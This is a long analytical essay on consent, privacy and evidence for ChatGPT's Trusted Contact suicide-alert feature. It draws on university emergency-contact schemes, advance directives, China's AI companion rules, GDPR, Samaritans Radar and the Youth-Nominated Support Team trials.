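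These records help show whether the people at highest risk will name anyone. In 2020, students with probable depression were somewhat less likely to opt in, with 0.63 times the odds of other students (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.72). If 92% of the other students opted in, about 88% of those with probable depression did too.

The result suggests that uptake depends heavily on how an organisation asks, although depression is not the same as being suicidal, and a student may trust a university's welfare staff more than an AI company. Bristol asks every student during a process they have to complete anyway, whereas ChatGPT users may never hear of Trusted Contact unless they look through the settings. If few people at risk have signed up for it, it may be because nobody asked them.

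However, consent that people give this easily may not mean much to them. *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts* (Linton, Biddle and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey that 2,637 Bristol students answered about six months after registering. More than half (54%) weren't sure whether they had opted in. Another 18% recalled not opting in, about three times the 6% implied by the 94% opt-in figure. Perhaps people who had refused were more willing to answer the survey, or perhaps some students had agreed but believed they hadn't, and would be surprised if the university called their emergency contact.

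Many of the students who remembered refusing explained why. The most common reason was not wanting to worry the contact, followed by wanting to tell the contact themselves. Some had reasons specific to their contact. One had named their scholarship provider, who might have withdrawn the money. Another's parents had threatened to take them out of university if they didn't seem happy enough. Students could have named a friend instead, but few of the comments mentioned this.

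Several of those who refused would still have accepted a call if they were suicidal. Linton and colleagues also cite a national survey of 14,072 undergraduates, in which 66% were happy for their university to contact their parents in extreme circumstances and another 15% in any circumstances, while 18% would never accept it. Most people apparently object more to alerts over something minor than to alerts in general.

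Universities differ in how much they let students refuse. About 30 had adopted opt-in schemes by 2022, according to Universities UK. The University of York's *Trusted contact* requires students to name an emergency contact. Naming a "Trusted Contact" (unrelated to OpenAI's feature) is optional and allows the university to step in before a situation becomes an emergency. Cranfield University's *Emergency contact policy* requires every student to name someone and, in exceptional cases, allows the university to contact that person without consent even when nobody's life is in danger.

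Students at Bristol can withdraw their consent at any time, but University of Bristol's *Request Wellbeing Support* says that staff can phone the contact without consent in an emergency. Opting in therefore only makes a difference when staff are seriously worried but nobody's life is at immediate risk. OpenAI has no such override, and alerts nobody about an adult who hasn't named a contact, however serious the conversation.

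The University of Bristol gets more than 90% of its students to agree by asking them all. A proposal published by HEPI, a higher education think tank, would instead enrol every student automatically unless they opted out, because students with mental health problems often don't respond to an invitation. Wonkhe's *It's time for a legislative response to student suicide*, by a lawyer for a bereaved family, also calls for reform. Requiring a yes or no answer gains most of what automatic enrolment would, without treating silence as consent. A chatbot company could ask the same question when someone opens an account, with "not now" as one of the answers.

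### Agreeing in March and refusing in November

Suppose Dana names Luis as her contact in March, when she is well. In November she tells ChatGPT that she wants to die, reads that it may notify him, and writes, "Please don't." Her request conflicts with the instruction she gave in March.

The argument for following the March instruction is that Dana expected that she would refuse help. She knows from earlier episodes that when she is suicidal she hides it and turns people away, and that afterwards she wishes someone had stepped in. She named Luis for this reason, so if her refusal cancels the alert, the arrangement fails in the one situation it was made for.

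In psychiatry, people can make this kind of decision ahead of time with a psychiatric advance directive. While well, they write down what treatment they want in a future crisis, and often who should speak for them. Many directives no longer apply if the person later objects, but a self-binding directive stays in force. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Washington State lets people choose, when they write a directive, whether they will be able to revoke it after losing the capacity to make decisions.

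Many people who might need a self-binding directive like the idea. Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder online for *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). Of the 565 who gave their views, 82% were in favour, and most of these said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. About 12% were against, some of them on human rights grounds. The respondents were volunteers, and bipolar disorder may cause a clearer break between being well and being unwell than many suicidal crises do.

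The comparison with Dana is weaker because a directive normally takes effect only once a clinician has found that the person can't make the decision at hand. Being suicidal doesn't prove that, and an OpenAI reviewer who reads a chat for a few minutes can't assess it. People also often write a directive with help from a clinician, whereas Dana may have spent two minutes on the settings page in March. If she is like the Bristol students, she may not remember what she agreed to.

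She may also know something in November that she didn't know in March. Perhaps Luis has lost his job and is barely coping himself, or has moved back in with a father she is afraid of. In that case she is refusing only Luis's help. Ignoring her would apply her earlier decision to circumstances it wasn't meant to cover, and could teach her to keep quiet next time.

An alert commits Dana to much less than a psychiatric directive does. Nobody holds her in hospital or gives her medication against her will, and she can tell Luis to go home. That makes it more reasonable to act without a formal test of capacity. But unlike a hospital stay, which eventually ends, the disclosure to Luis can't be reversed once he has read the alert.

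There is little direct evidence on what users want when they have agreed to an alert in advance but refuse it at the time. Funnell, Spadaro and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Apps for Mental Health Assessment With Recommendations for Future Design*, interviewed 16 people in the UK with experience of mental health problems. One wanted "two layers of consent", a general one on joining the app and another just before it shared anything. Another thought an app should share automatically if someone disclosed enough risk, as long as it had warned them that it would. The paper quotes only one person for each view, and both were talking about sending results to a clinician, not a friend. The two views are compatible, since an app could ask before sharing in ordinary cases and override a refusal only when the risk is high.

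The focus groups that Ursula Whiteside described to NPR favoured naming someone in advance. When Whiteside tried Trusted Contact herself, she found the steps simple but thought they might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset, which is another reason to choose someone early. By her account, the groups wanted somebody "they could reach out to" in a crisis. That doesn't show that they would want the system to contact that person over their objection.

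A fair design would let Dana decide in March, when she names Luis, what ChatGPT should do if she later refuses an alert. When it asks her, ChatGPT could explain that some people refuse help when they most need it. If she agrees to have a later refusal overridden, OpenAI should send the alert when the reviewer thinks she may act soon. If the danger seems less immediate, there is time to respect her refusal, keep talking and ask again. Reviewers will sometimes misjudge how immediate the danger is, since even clinicians often disagree about how severe a risk is, but Dana would at least have accepted that possibility herself.

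If Dana objects to Luis in particular, ChatGPT should ask who would be better and hold back the message to him. Some users will invent a reason to stop the alert, and some of them will be in danger. That is a real drawback, but the system can't check whether a brother has become a threat, and Dana can. If she can't suggest anyone else, the reviewer should treat the case as one with no contact and consider whether it needs an emergency service.

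When she removes Luis on an ordinary day, OpenAI should accept it. People fall out, divorce and move away, and a decision to bind oneself in a crisis shouldn't tie anyone to one person permanently. Universities UK recommends that universities ask students every year to update their contacts, and suggests that a student who has developed a drug problem may no longer want a parent as the contact. A yearly reminder from ChatGPT would also mean that Dana's agreement was never more than a year old when somebody relied on it.

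### Whether the contact has agreed

Luis has to accept an invitation before Trusted Contact is switched on. The main argument for this step is that he would be expected to help if he received an alert. He may be ill, live abroad or have lost someone to suicide, and he is entitled to decline. A contact who has agreed is also less likely to mistake the alert for a scam, and may have talked to Dana about what would help.

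Requiring contacts to accept an invitation first leaves some users with nobody to alert. A friend who never opens the invitation might have come at once if they had received the alert. Most people would rather get an unexpected message about a suicidal friend than not know, so it seems harsh to withhold one because of an unread email. OpenAI could avoid this by asking users whether it may alert their contact in an emergency even if the contact hasn't replied. The alert would then have to explain much more to the contact.

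Universities UK's guidance leaves it to students to get the consent of the person they list and to explain what the university might use the details for. Some universities describe the contact as "contracting in" to a shared effort to keep the student safe. But the university doesn't necessarily check that the student has asked, so the contact may first learn of the arrangement when student services calls. In Universities UK's *Suicide safer survey responses*, 94 of the 100 universities that replied had adopted the guidance or planned to.

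The nominated person scheme in England and Wales uses a much more formal kind of consent. When doctors detain someone under the Mental Health Act 1983, the patient's "nearest relative" gets certain powers. The law picks this relative from a fixed list that starts with a husband, wife or civil partner, and the patient has no say, even if the relative has abused them. The Mental Health Act 2025 replaces the nearest relative with a person the patient nominates, who can be a friend.

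The patient nominates someone in writing while they have the capacity to do so. The nominated person signs to accept, and can resign later. A health or care professional or an independent advocate must also sign as a witness, to confirm that they have no reason to suspect pressure or fraud, or to think the nominated person is unsuitable. If a patient has not nominated anyone and lacks the capacity to do so, a mental health professional can appoint someone.

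Parliament passed the Act in October 2025, but the nearest relative keeps the powers until ministers bring separate regulations into force that replace the nearest relative with the nominated person. The government expected to phase in the whole Act over up to ten years. The Act also provides for "advance choice documents", in which people record their wishes about future treatment. Clinicians must take these into account but can depart from them, so they are not self-binding directives.

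An AI company couldn't reasonably require a professional witness every time a user names a contact. The nominated person needs stronger safeguards because the role carries legal power, including the power to object to a detention and to seek the patient's discharge, whereas a contact like Luis only gets a message. But with a witness, someone other than the two parties considers whether the choice is free, and no step in Trusted Contact does this. A partner who has forced a user to sign up can therefore accept the invitation as easily as a contact the user chose freely.

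The contact's freedom to leave matters because people usually accept the role without knowing how long it will last. An ex-boyfriend who agreed two years ago may now be the last person who should get the alert, and he may realize this before the user does anything about it. He should be able to leave with one click in the original invitation, without contacting OpenAI's support staff. OpenAI should then promptly tell the user that the role is vacant.

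### China's compulsory contact

China has gone furthest in writing contacts into law. Five government bodies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July, Duball reported in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

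The Measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional support. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the Measures appear unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

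Article 12 requires a provider to make users register and supply necessary information, including their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotions, the service has to respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. It also requires the provider to intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact if the user is clearly in a situation that threatens life or health, such as attempting suicide or self-harm. The same duty applies if the user faces or has already suffered a major financial loss.

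The government's first draft was different. It appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), which invited public comments until late January 2026.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to supply a contact | Minors and older users | All users |
| When the provider contacts that person | The user explicitly says they will attempt suicide or self-harm; for older users, also danger to health or property | Clear danger to life or health, or major financial loss, for any user |
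| Whether a human takes over the chat | Yes, when the user states such an intention | Not required |
| Fines in the text itself | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) |

The draft required providers to reach the emergency contact of any user who spoke of suicide, but it didn't require most adults to name one. The final text closes this gap by requiring every user to name a contact. The government could instead have limited the providers' duty to users who had chosen to name someone, which would have been closer to OpenAI's approach.

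Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, called the human takeover logistically complicated. They also cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. Dropping the takeover avoids that shock, but the final text does not require a person to read the conversation before the provider phones a family member. A provider could therefore comply with software alone, in which case a false alarm would reach the family without anyone having checked it.

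When a service requires a contact, a child doesn't choose who it is, because the law determines the child's guardian. An adult can apparently name anyone, including a friend, but must name someone to use the service.

This matters most for people who have nobody suitable to name. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that many had no one they trusted to talk to. If Chinese users are at all similar, many will have to name someone they would never confide in, or make up a number. The Measures don't require the provider to check that the number works, so a user with an invented contact will look protected in the company's records until a crisis.

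The Measures don't require contacts to agree to the role either, and give them no right to leave it. A woman in Chengdu could get a call from a company she has never heard of, telling her that a former colleague is in danger or has lost a lot of money. Fraudsters in China often phone people about relatives in trouble, so she might well hang up.

For suicide, the Chinese rule may be close to what most people would accept, since the threshold is clear danger and about four in five of the British undergraduates were happy for their university to call their parents in extreme circumstances. Financial loss is harder to justify on those grounds. Someone who fills in an emergency contact is probably thinking of an accident or illness, as Universities UK warns about such forms, and a man who has lost his savings to a scam may fear his wife finding out more than the loss. He had to name her to use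 the app, and the Measures give him no right to stop the call.

China could keep most of the protection and fix much of this by letting adults answer "nobody", asking contacts to confirm their consent, and giving users a separate choice about money. Providers can already ask contacts to confirm, since the Measures don't forbid it. The government would have to amend Articles 12 and 13 to make the other two changes.

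## What the alert reveals and who holds the data

When Dana names Luis as her contact, she agrees that OpenAI may tell him something about her in a crisis. The alert includes very little, and most of what she typed stays with OpenAI. But other people and companies handle some of the information before he sees the alert.

### From Dana's chat to Luis's phone

| Who | What they can learn about Dana |
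|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated monitoring | The conversation as she typed it |
| The human reviewer | The flagged conversation, including anything in it about other people |
| The email provider, phone network or messaging app | That OpenAI sent Luis a message, and often the text of it |
| Luis | That she discussed suicide in a way that may be serious |

The reviewer learns far more than Luis does. If Dana spent an hour describing an argument with him before she mentioned suicide, the reviewer may read her account of it, which Luis won't see. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers are its own employees, but its *Europe privacy policy* allows outside vendors, including vendors of "support and safety services", to handle personal data on OpenAI's instructions.

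Dana can delete the conversation the next morning, and OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The policy makes exceptions for safety and legal reasons, such as banned accounts, subpoenas and payment records. Dana can't tell from this whether OpenAI would keep a conversation that a reviewer had read. Keeping it for a while is reasonable because nobody can check the reviewer's decision without the text, but OpenAI should say for how long.

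ChatGPT may also have made a safety summary, which is a second, temporary record of what the user said. OpenAI uses a separate model to write these summaries and limits them to facts relevant to safety.

The alert then leaves OpenAI's systems, unless Luis gets it in the ChatGPT app. Email providers can usually read the messages they store, and phone networks can read ordinary texts. WhatsApp encrypts messages in transit, though a business may have Meta or another company handle its side of the conversation. OpenAI strongly recommends that Dana supply both an email address and a phone number for Luis. Supplying both makes him more likely to see the alert but may send it through more companies. That seems worth it, because a missed alert is a bigger danger to her than sending the alert through another company.

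Luis can also pass the news on, for example by forwarding the alert to their mother. European data protection law doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so Dana could only complain to him.

### What the alert tells Luis

In its sample alert, OpenAI tells the contact that it recently detected a conversation in which the user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". The contact doesn't see the transcript but learns what is probably the most sensitive fact in it.

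The sample also leaves out that a trained person read the conversation, which could be included without reducing Dana's privacy. Because the sample also includes a warning that "our systems" may misinterpret what people write, Luis could take the alert for a computer's guess. That mistake matters because a flag confirmed by a reviewer is much more likely to be real than one from software alone.

The sample also doesn't mention that Dana already knows Luis may hear about this. OpenAI suggests several openers to contacts, including "I have been thinking about you." Luis might choose it to avoid revealing that he got an alert, and Dana, who has read the warning, might find it evasive.

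OpenAI could have told Luis less, or much more:

- **A request:** "Dana may need some support. Please check in with her."
- **A stated reason:** "Dana discussed suicide with ChatGPT in a way that may be serious. Please check in with her."
- **A summary with quotations:** "Dana told ChatGPT tonight that she wants to die and has chosen a day. She wrote, 'Luis is sick of me, I can hear it in his voice.'"

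| Message | What Luis gains | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A reason to call, but little idea how serious it is | Almost nothing, if a stranger sees it |
| Stated reason | He knows to ask about suicide | Her suicidal thoughts, to anyone who sees it |
| Summary with quotations | He knows how urgent it is and what is troubling her | Her private opinions, and perhaps other people's secrets |

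Even if the alert doesn't give the reason, Luis can work it out if he remembers what he signed up for, because OpenAI describes suicide as the only trigger for these alerts. But after eight months he may have forgotten, and send a cheerful text to someone he thinks is lonely. OpenAI advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide if they are worried, because research shows that asking doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. Luis is much more likely to ask if the alert gives the reason.

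If the alert quoted Dana, Luis might recognise a line from her novel and realise that it was a false alarm, which the reviewer couldn't have known. But the remark about his voice could hurt him long after the crisis is over. Dana would also know that ChatGPT might send her brother anything she typed, word for word, and she might start holding things back.

Stating the reason seems the best of the three options, as long as OpenAI adds a sentence when the reviewer thinks the danger is immediate. Luis would then know whether to leave work now or call this evening, without reading any of Dana's words. Some users will want a vaguer message, and OpenAI could let them choose one when they name the contact.

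### What Luis can learn without an alert

When Dana invites Luis, he receives her name, her contact details and an explanation of the role. He may conclude that she has had suicidal thoughts, even if she has never told him and even if he declines. Asking for his agreement therefore reduces Dana's privacy. Bristol's students avoid this problem because the university doesn't have to write to the people they list. If OpenAI asked every adult user to name someone, an invitation would reveal little about the sender, just as naming an emergency contact on a gym membership form reveals little about the member.

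Other people may see the alert before Luis does. The first sentence of the sample contains Dana's name and the word "suicide", and a phone is most likely to show that sentence on a locked screen. If his phone is lying on a table at work, his colleagues could read it. OpenAI's launch announcement pictured phone notifications that someone may need support, so OpenAI may keep the reason out of some previews. Leaving the reason out of an email is harder, because a message that asks Luis to click a link for important news about his sister looks like a scam. Anyone looking over Dana's shoulder could also read the warning that ChatGPT may notify Luis.

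Even months without an alert are only weak evidence that Dana is well. Luis would also hear nothing if she had stopped using ChatGPT, if she had only hinted at suicide, or if the alert had gone to his spam folder. Suppose she has a 5% chance of a crisis in any month, she would tell ChatGPT about it 30% of the time, and 80% of those conversations would lead to an alert he sees. He would then see an alert in only 24% of crises. After a month without one, the chance that she had a crisis that month falls from 5% to about 3.8%.

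The numbers are invented, but the lack of an alert is weak evidence that Dana is safe unless Dana tells ChatGPT nearly everything. OpenAI warns contacts that an alert may be wrong. It should also warn them that not getting one means little. Otherwise, Luis might call less often because he expects an alert if something is wrong, and Dana could end up less safe.

### What OpenAI holds about Luis

Luis may never have used ChatGPT, but OpenAI gets his name, email address and perhaps his phone number from Dana. It also records the invitation's outcome, including whether he accepted it, declined it or let it expire. OpenAI says it uses this information only to run and secure the feature, and keeps it only as long as needed, though it may keep some of it longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. Its help pages don't give a number of days. If Luis declines, Dana can never invite him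 again, so OpenAI presumably has to keep some record of his refusal.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to have one of six legal bases for using personal data. For the contact's data, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" in providing safety features and protecting people's lives and health. It may also rely on "vital interests" when there is a serious or imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.

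The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains the test for legitimate interests in its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). An organisation has to meet three conditions:

1. It, or someone else, has an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time.
2. It needs the data for that interest, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
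3. The interests and rights of the person whose data it uses don't outweigh that interest.

The third condition depends partly on how the use affects the person and whether they would reasonably expect it. OpenAI can probably meet all three for Luis's email address. Protecting Dana is a lawful interest, OpenAI can't write to Luis without an address, and one unexpected invitation is a small intrusion. He can object by declining the invitation or by removing himself later. OpenAI would find it harder to justify keeping his phone number for years after he left.

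Vital interests are a much narrower basis. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a law that still closely follows the EU's. The ICO's *Vital interests* gives the example of an employer who tells an ambulance crew about the health of a worker unconscious from an allergic reaction. When organisations use one person's data to save another's life, the ICO advises them to look for a different basis first, such as legitimate interests. OpenAI's approach to Luis's data fits this advice.

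### Why the law is stricter about Dana's data

Dana's data is about her health, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Under Article 9, an organisation that uses it has to meet a condition in addition to having a legal basis.

Under the ICO's *What is special category data?*, a company that tries to infer something about a person's health is using health data, even when it is unsure of the inference. A suicide flag on Dana's conversation is therefore health data, even if she was only quoting a song.

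The Article 9 conditions include vital interests but not legitimate interests. The vital interests condition applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The ICO states that an organisation can't use it for someone who is able to consent and refuses. Being suicidal doesn't by itself make a person incapable of consenting, so the condition won't cover many of the people who write to ChatGPT about suicide.

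That leaves explicit consent as the most obvious condition, and Dana may have given it when she ticked the box in settings. OpenAI doesn't name the condition it relies on. Its European privacy policy lists safety alerts about teenagers as an example of vital interests, but doesn't mention Trusted Contact.

The choice of condition matters because the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time. If Dana reads the warning and writes "Please don't," she has arguably withdrawn hers. So an arrangement that lets her decide in March to have OpenAI override her refusal in November may be hard to use in Europe, even if she finds it sensible when she is well.

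UK law is a little less restrictive for companies. The ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026) covers a newer legal basis for certain purposes that the law has approved in advance, including safeguarding. According to the ICO's *Safeguarding condition*, an organisation can use this basis for an adult if it has reasonable cause to suspect that the person needs care and support, is at risk of harm, and can't protect themselves because of those needs. Only some suicidal users would fit this description. A company would still have to meet an Article 9 condition. The Data Protection Act 2018 includes one for safeguarding people at risk, which in some cases doesn't require consent.

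### Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free web app that sent subscribers alerts about other people without their consent (Samaritans, 2014). The app searched the tweets of every account a subscriber followed on Twitter for worrying words and phrases, such as "help me" and "hate myself" (*Samaritans suspends app*, The Independent). When it found one, it automatically emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet, with advice on how to offer support.

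Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a friend's tweet they had missed. It cited a 2013 study that found an association between worrying tweets and suicide rates. But the study compared US states, so it couldn't show that the person who wrote a particular tweet was in danger.

Many Twitter users objected, including people with mental health problems. Nobody had told them about the monitoring or asked for their consent. According to the digital rights group EDRi, they could opt out by direct message or make all their tweets private, but only if they knew the app existed. Critics also feared that bullies would use it, and that people would censor their tweets and lose a community that supported them.

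Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after launch, and apologised a week later. It closed the app for good in March 2015 and deleted the data. Its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, conceded that Radar "was not the right online tool", as Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) reported.

In December 2014 the ICO wrote to Samaritans that it was legally responsible for the data, which it had denied, because it had decided how and why the app used them. Samaritans had also told users that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. The ICO disagreed, reasoning that people who tweet in public don't expect a suicide charity to email their followers about it, and that such an email carries more weight than the tweet alone. A privacy blogger obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and published it in Information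 Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015).

Samaritans had also stored the flagged tweets and a count of flags for each account, so it had a record of how often someone had seemed distressed. The ICO cited media figures that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, and questioned whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair.

The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and "was unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. This was milder than the blog's headline, which said that Radar had failed to comply. The ICO also knew of no complaints that anyone had suffered damage during the short time the app was available.

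Radar let people sign up for alerts about others who had not signed up themselves, and each alert took the subscriber straight to the tweet. Trusted Contact requires the user to sign up and the contact to accept. A reviewer checks each case, and the contact never sees what the user wrote. China's companion rule falls between the two on consent, because users know they have supplied a contact but can't use the service without one.

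However, OpenAI monitors private conversations, which can reveal far more than tweets, and Dana's consent doesn't answer every objection to Radar. She may still censor herself, avoiding the word "suicide" on a bad night because Luis might hear about it, and she may then lose the only place where she had been honest.

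## Whether support from chosen people and peers reduces harm

Telling Luis about Dana's suicidal thoughts is worth the loss of privacy only if his help makes her safer. Nobody appears to have published a trial of an AI alert to a chosen contact. The survey of AI users by Varadarajan and colleagues linked a chatbot's suggestions to contact with a trusted person, but such contact doesn't necessarily make someone safer. The best evidence on safety comes from programmes in which professionals, rather than software, brought in the helpers.

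The closest of these is the Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST), which the psychologist Cheryl King and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed for teenagers in hospital after a suicide attempt or serious suicidal thoughts. Each teenager names a few trusted adults, who learn how to help and then stay in touch with the teenager for some months after discharge.

### How a nominated support team works

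CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates programmes, describes the second version of YST in its profile *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*. A mental health professional helped the teenager choose adults from their family, school or neighbourhood, then invited those adults to a session of about an hour. The adults learned there about the teenager's diagnosis and treatment plan, the warning signs of suicide, how to reach emergency services, and how to talk with the teenager.

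For the next three months, the programme encouraged each adult to contact the teenager every week. The adult might ask what the teenager had been doing, listen to worries and help solve problems, or encourage the teenager to keep going to therapy. The professional also telephoned each adult weekly to see how things were going. The professionals were psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses with at least three years' experience. They took 12 hours of training in the programme, passed an exam and had weekly supervision.

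The teenagers named 3.4 adults on average. If every adult had received every weekly call, a professional would have made about 40 calls for each teenager.

Trusted Contact requires much less of everyone. Luis gets one short message with no information about Dana's diagnosis or treatment, and nobody phones him a week later to ask how she is. He hears from OpenAI only if Dana writes something alarming. The YST adults were supposed to get in touch every week even if the teenager seemed fine, so a teenager who was hiding suicidal thoughts could still get a visit.

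In both YST and OpenAI's system, the person at risk names the helper, and the helper has to agree. In YST, parents also have to approve the adults. Neither expects the helper to be a professional. According to the University of Michigan Medical School's *Youth-Nominated Support Team*, supporters aren't responsible for the choices the young person makes, and OpenAI tells contacts something similar.

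### The two original trials

King and colleagues tested the first version on 289 teenagers, 197 of them girls (*Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*, 2006). They randomly assigned about half to usual treatment alone and half to usual treatment plus a support team for six months. In this version, the team could include one friend of the teenager's own age. The supporters had 1.5 to 2 hours of training, according to *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm* (Iyengar, Snowden and colleagues, 2018).

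Overall, the programme made no detectable difference to suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, other symptoms or everyday functioning. Girls with a support team reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than other girls, but only when the researchers compared just the girls who had taken part. This comparison is less reliable than comparing everyone as assigned, because girls who stay with a programme may have calmer homes or more willing adults around them. In both analyses, parents reported better functioning among girls assigned to a support team.

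The second trial, *Youth-Nominated Support Team–Version II for Suicidal Adolescents* (2009), was larger. It assigned 223 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to a support team plus usual treatment and 225 to usual treatment alone. King and colleagues allowed only adults on the teams this time and shortened the programme to three months.

The researchers reported "very limited positive effects". Among teenagers who had attempted suicide more than once, suicidal thoughts fell faster during the first six weeks with a support team, but the advantage didn't last. Those without a history of several attempts functioned a little better at three and 12 months. The programme had no effect on suicide attempts. The apparent benefit for girls did not reappear either, as the programme's effects did not differ significantly between boys and girls by 12 months.

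These results may be weak because the teenagers got less support than planned. The National Mentoring Resource Center's *Youth-Nominated Support Team* reports that the average adult made 9.5 contacts over the 12 weeks, 7.6 of them in person. Nearly a third of the teenagers had fewer than two adults who stayed in touch throughout, even though the adults had accepted the role, attended training and received phone calls from a professional. Luis has also accepted a role, but nobody will notice if he calls Dana once and then stops.

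The researchers also wondered whether the programme had made some teenagers feel like more of a burden, because several adults were now giving up time for them, but they had no data on this. Trusted Contact might carry the same risk. A user who already thinks her brother would be better off without her may feel worse when he cancels his plans to come over, though she may also be surprised that he wants to come.

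### Two deaths against thirteen

King, Arango and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, searched the National Death Index, a US register of deaths, for all 448 participants in the second YST trial, 11 to 14 years after they joined it. Two people from the support-team group had died, compared with 13 from the usual-treatment group. For the ten years before this study, YST had seemed sensible but not very effective.

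The hazard ratio was 6.62, meaning that people in the usual-treatment group died at 6.62 times the rate of those who had a support team. Psychiatric News Alert's *Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents May Reduce Long-Term Mortality* (2019) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 29.3, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) lists the causes:

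| Cause of death | Support team (223 people) | Usual treatment (225 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 0 | 8 |
| Suicide | 1 | 3 |
| Heart infection related to drug use | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic accident | 0 | 1 |
| Homicide | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **13** |

Drug deaths account for most of the difference. The programme group had one suicide and the comparison group had three, which is too few to show that the programme prevented suicide, although some of the overdoses may have been unconfirmed suicides.

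If the effect is real, it is remarkably large, with about one fewer death for every 20 teenagers who had a support team. The study also has strengths. The staff who matched names to the register didn't know who had been in which group, and they counted everyone in the group originally assigned, including those who dropped out. The support-team group reported using more alcohol and drugs than the other group when the trial began, so one would have expected it to have more overdoses, not fewer.

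But the result depends on very few deaths. If three more people in the support-team group had died, for example from overdoses in one town, the count would have been five against 13, and a simple comparison of the groups would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The researchers also hadn't named overall mortality as a main outcome when they planned the trial, and a trial that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a difference by luck. If a programme does nothing and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The p-value here was 0.004, and the chance that at least one of ten such tests would come out that low is about 4%. Luck isn't the obvious explanation, but it remains plausible, especially as the same trial had found so little in its first year.

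Even if the programme saved lives, the study probably overestimates how many. There were so few deaths that only a very large difference could have reached statistical significance, so a trial that detected a modest effect would usually overestimate it.

It's also hard to see how three months of support could have had such a large effect years later. All the deaths occurred between the ages of 18 and 28. King and colleagues point out that teenagers with a support team got more treatment in the first year. They attended 26.2 therapy sessions on average, compared with 22.5, and 12.1% received outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol, compared with 6.0%. If those percentages held for everyone in the trial, about 14 more people got drug or alcohol treatment. For that alone to explain nine fewer drug-related deaths, most of those 14 would have had to die of an overdose or infection without it.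 Either something else helped too, perhaps that the teenagers got used to accepting help from adults, or chance accounts for part of the gap.

The follow-up led CrimeSolutions to raise its rating of the programme from "No Effects", given in 2014, to "Promising" after a new review in 2020. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, called the evidence suggestive and wanted a second trial to check the effect on deaths.

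That trial doesn't seem to have happened yet. The University of Michigan says YST is "still being tested". The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Digital Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST) Program* lists a study of an online version as completed, but that study was meant to get users' feedback and an early idea of whether the version helps. *Combining the Youth-Nominated Support Team with CBT for Black adolescents* describes a pilot with 15 participants in Detroit, and *Youth-Nominated Support Team for Probation to prevent suicide in teens* describes one with about 40. Neither pilot has a control group, and both are too small to detect a difference in deaths. Researchers would need hundreds of participants and another decade to detect one, or several thousand participants and less time.

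### Why the later meta-analysis doesn't settle it

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, which should help when deaths are rare. Mughal, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm*, combined 24 trials with 3,470 adolescents, most of whom had harmed themselves. Six people died after receiving a treatment being tested, and 15 died in the comparison groups. The pooled difference in the risk of death was about 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.8, so the treatments had no clear effect on mortality.

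Most of the deaths come from the YST trial itself, so this is weaker evidence against the YST result than it looks. Mughal and colleagues withheld the number of deaths in each trial to protect confidentiality, but they included the 2019 YST follow-up, and King and colleagues had already published its 15 deaths. That leaves six deaths across the other 23 trials combined, four among people who got the treatments and two in the comparison groups.

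The YST trial supplied 15 of the 21 deaths but hardly affected the pooled result. The method gives the most weight to trials that seem to measure the risk precisely, and a large trial with almost no deaths looks much more precise than one with 15. The YST trial got only about 3% of the weight, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. This also explains why the pooled result barely changed when Mughal and colleagues left out one trial at a time.

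The meta-analysis neither confirms nor refutes the YST result. Most of the other trials followed people too briefly to observe many deaths, and all but the two YST trials tested treatments such as family therapy and cognitive behavioural therapy, not teams of chosen helpers.

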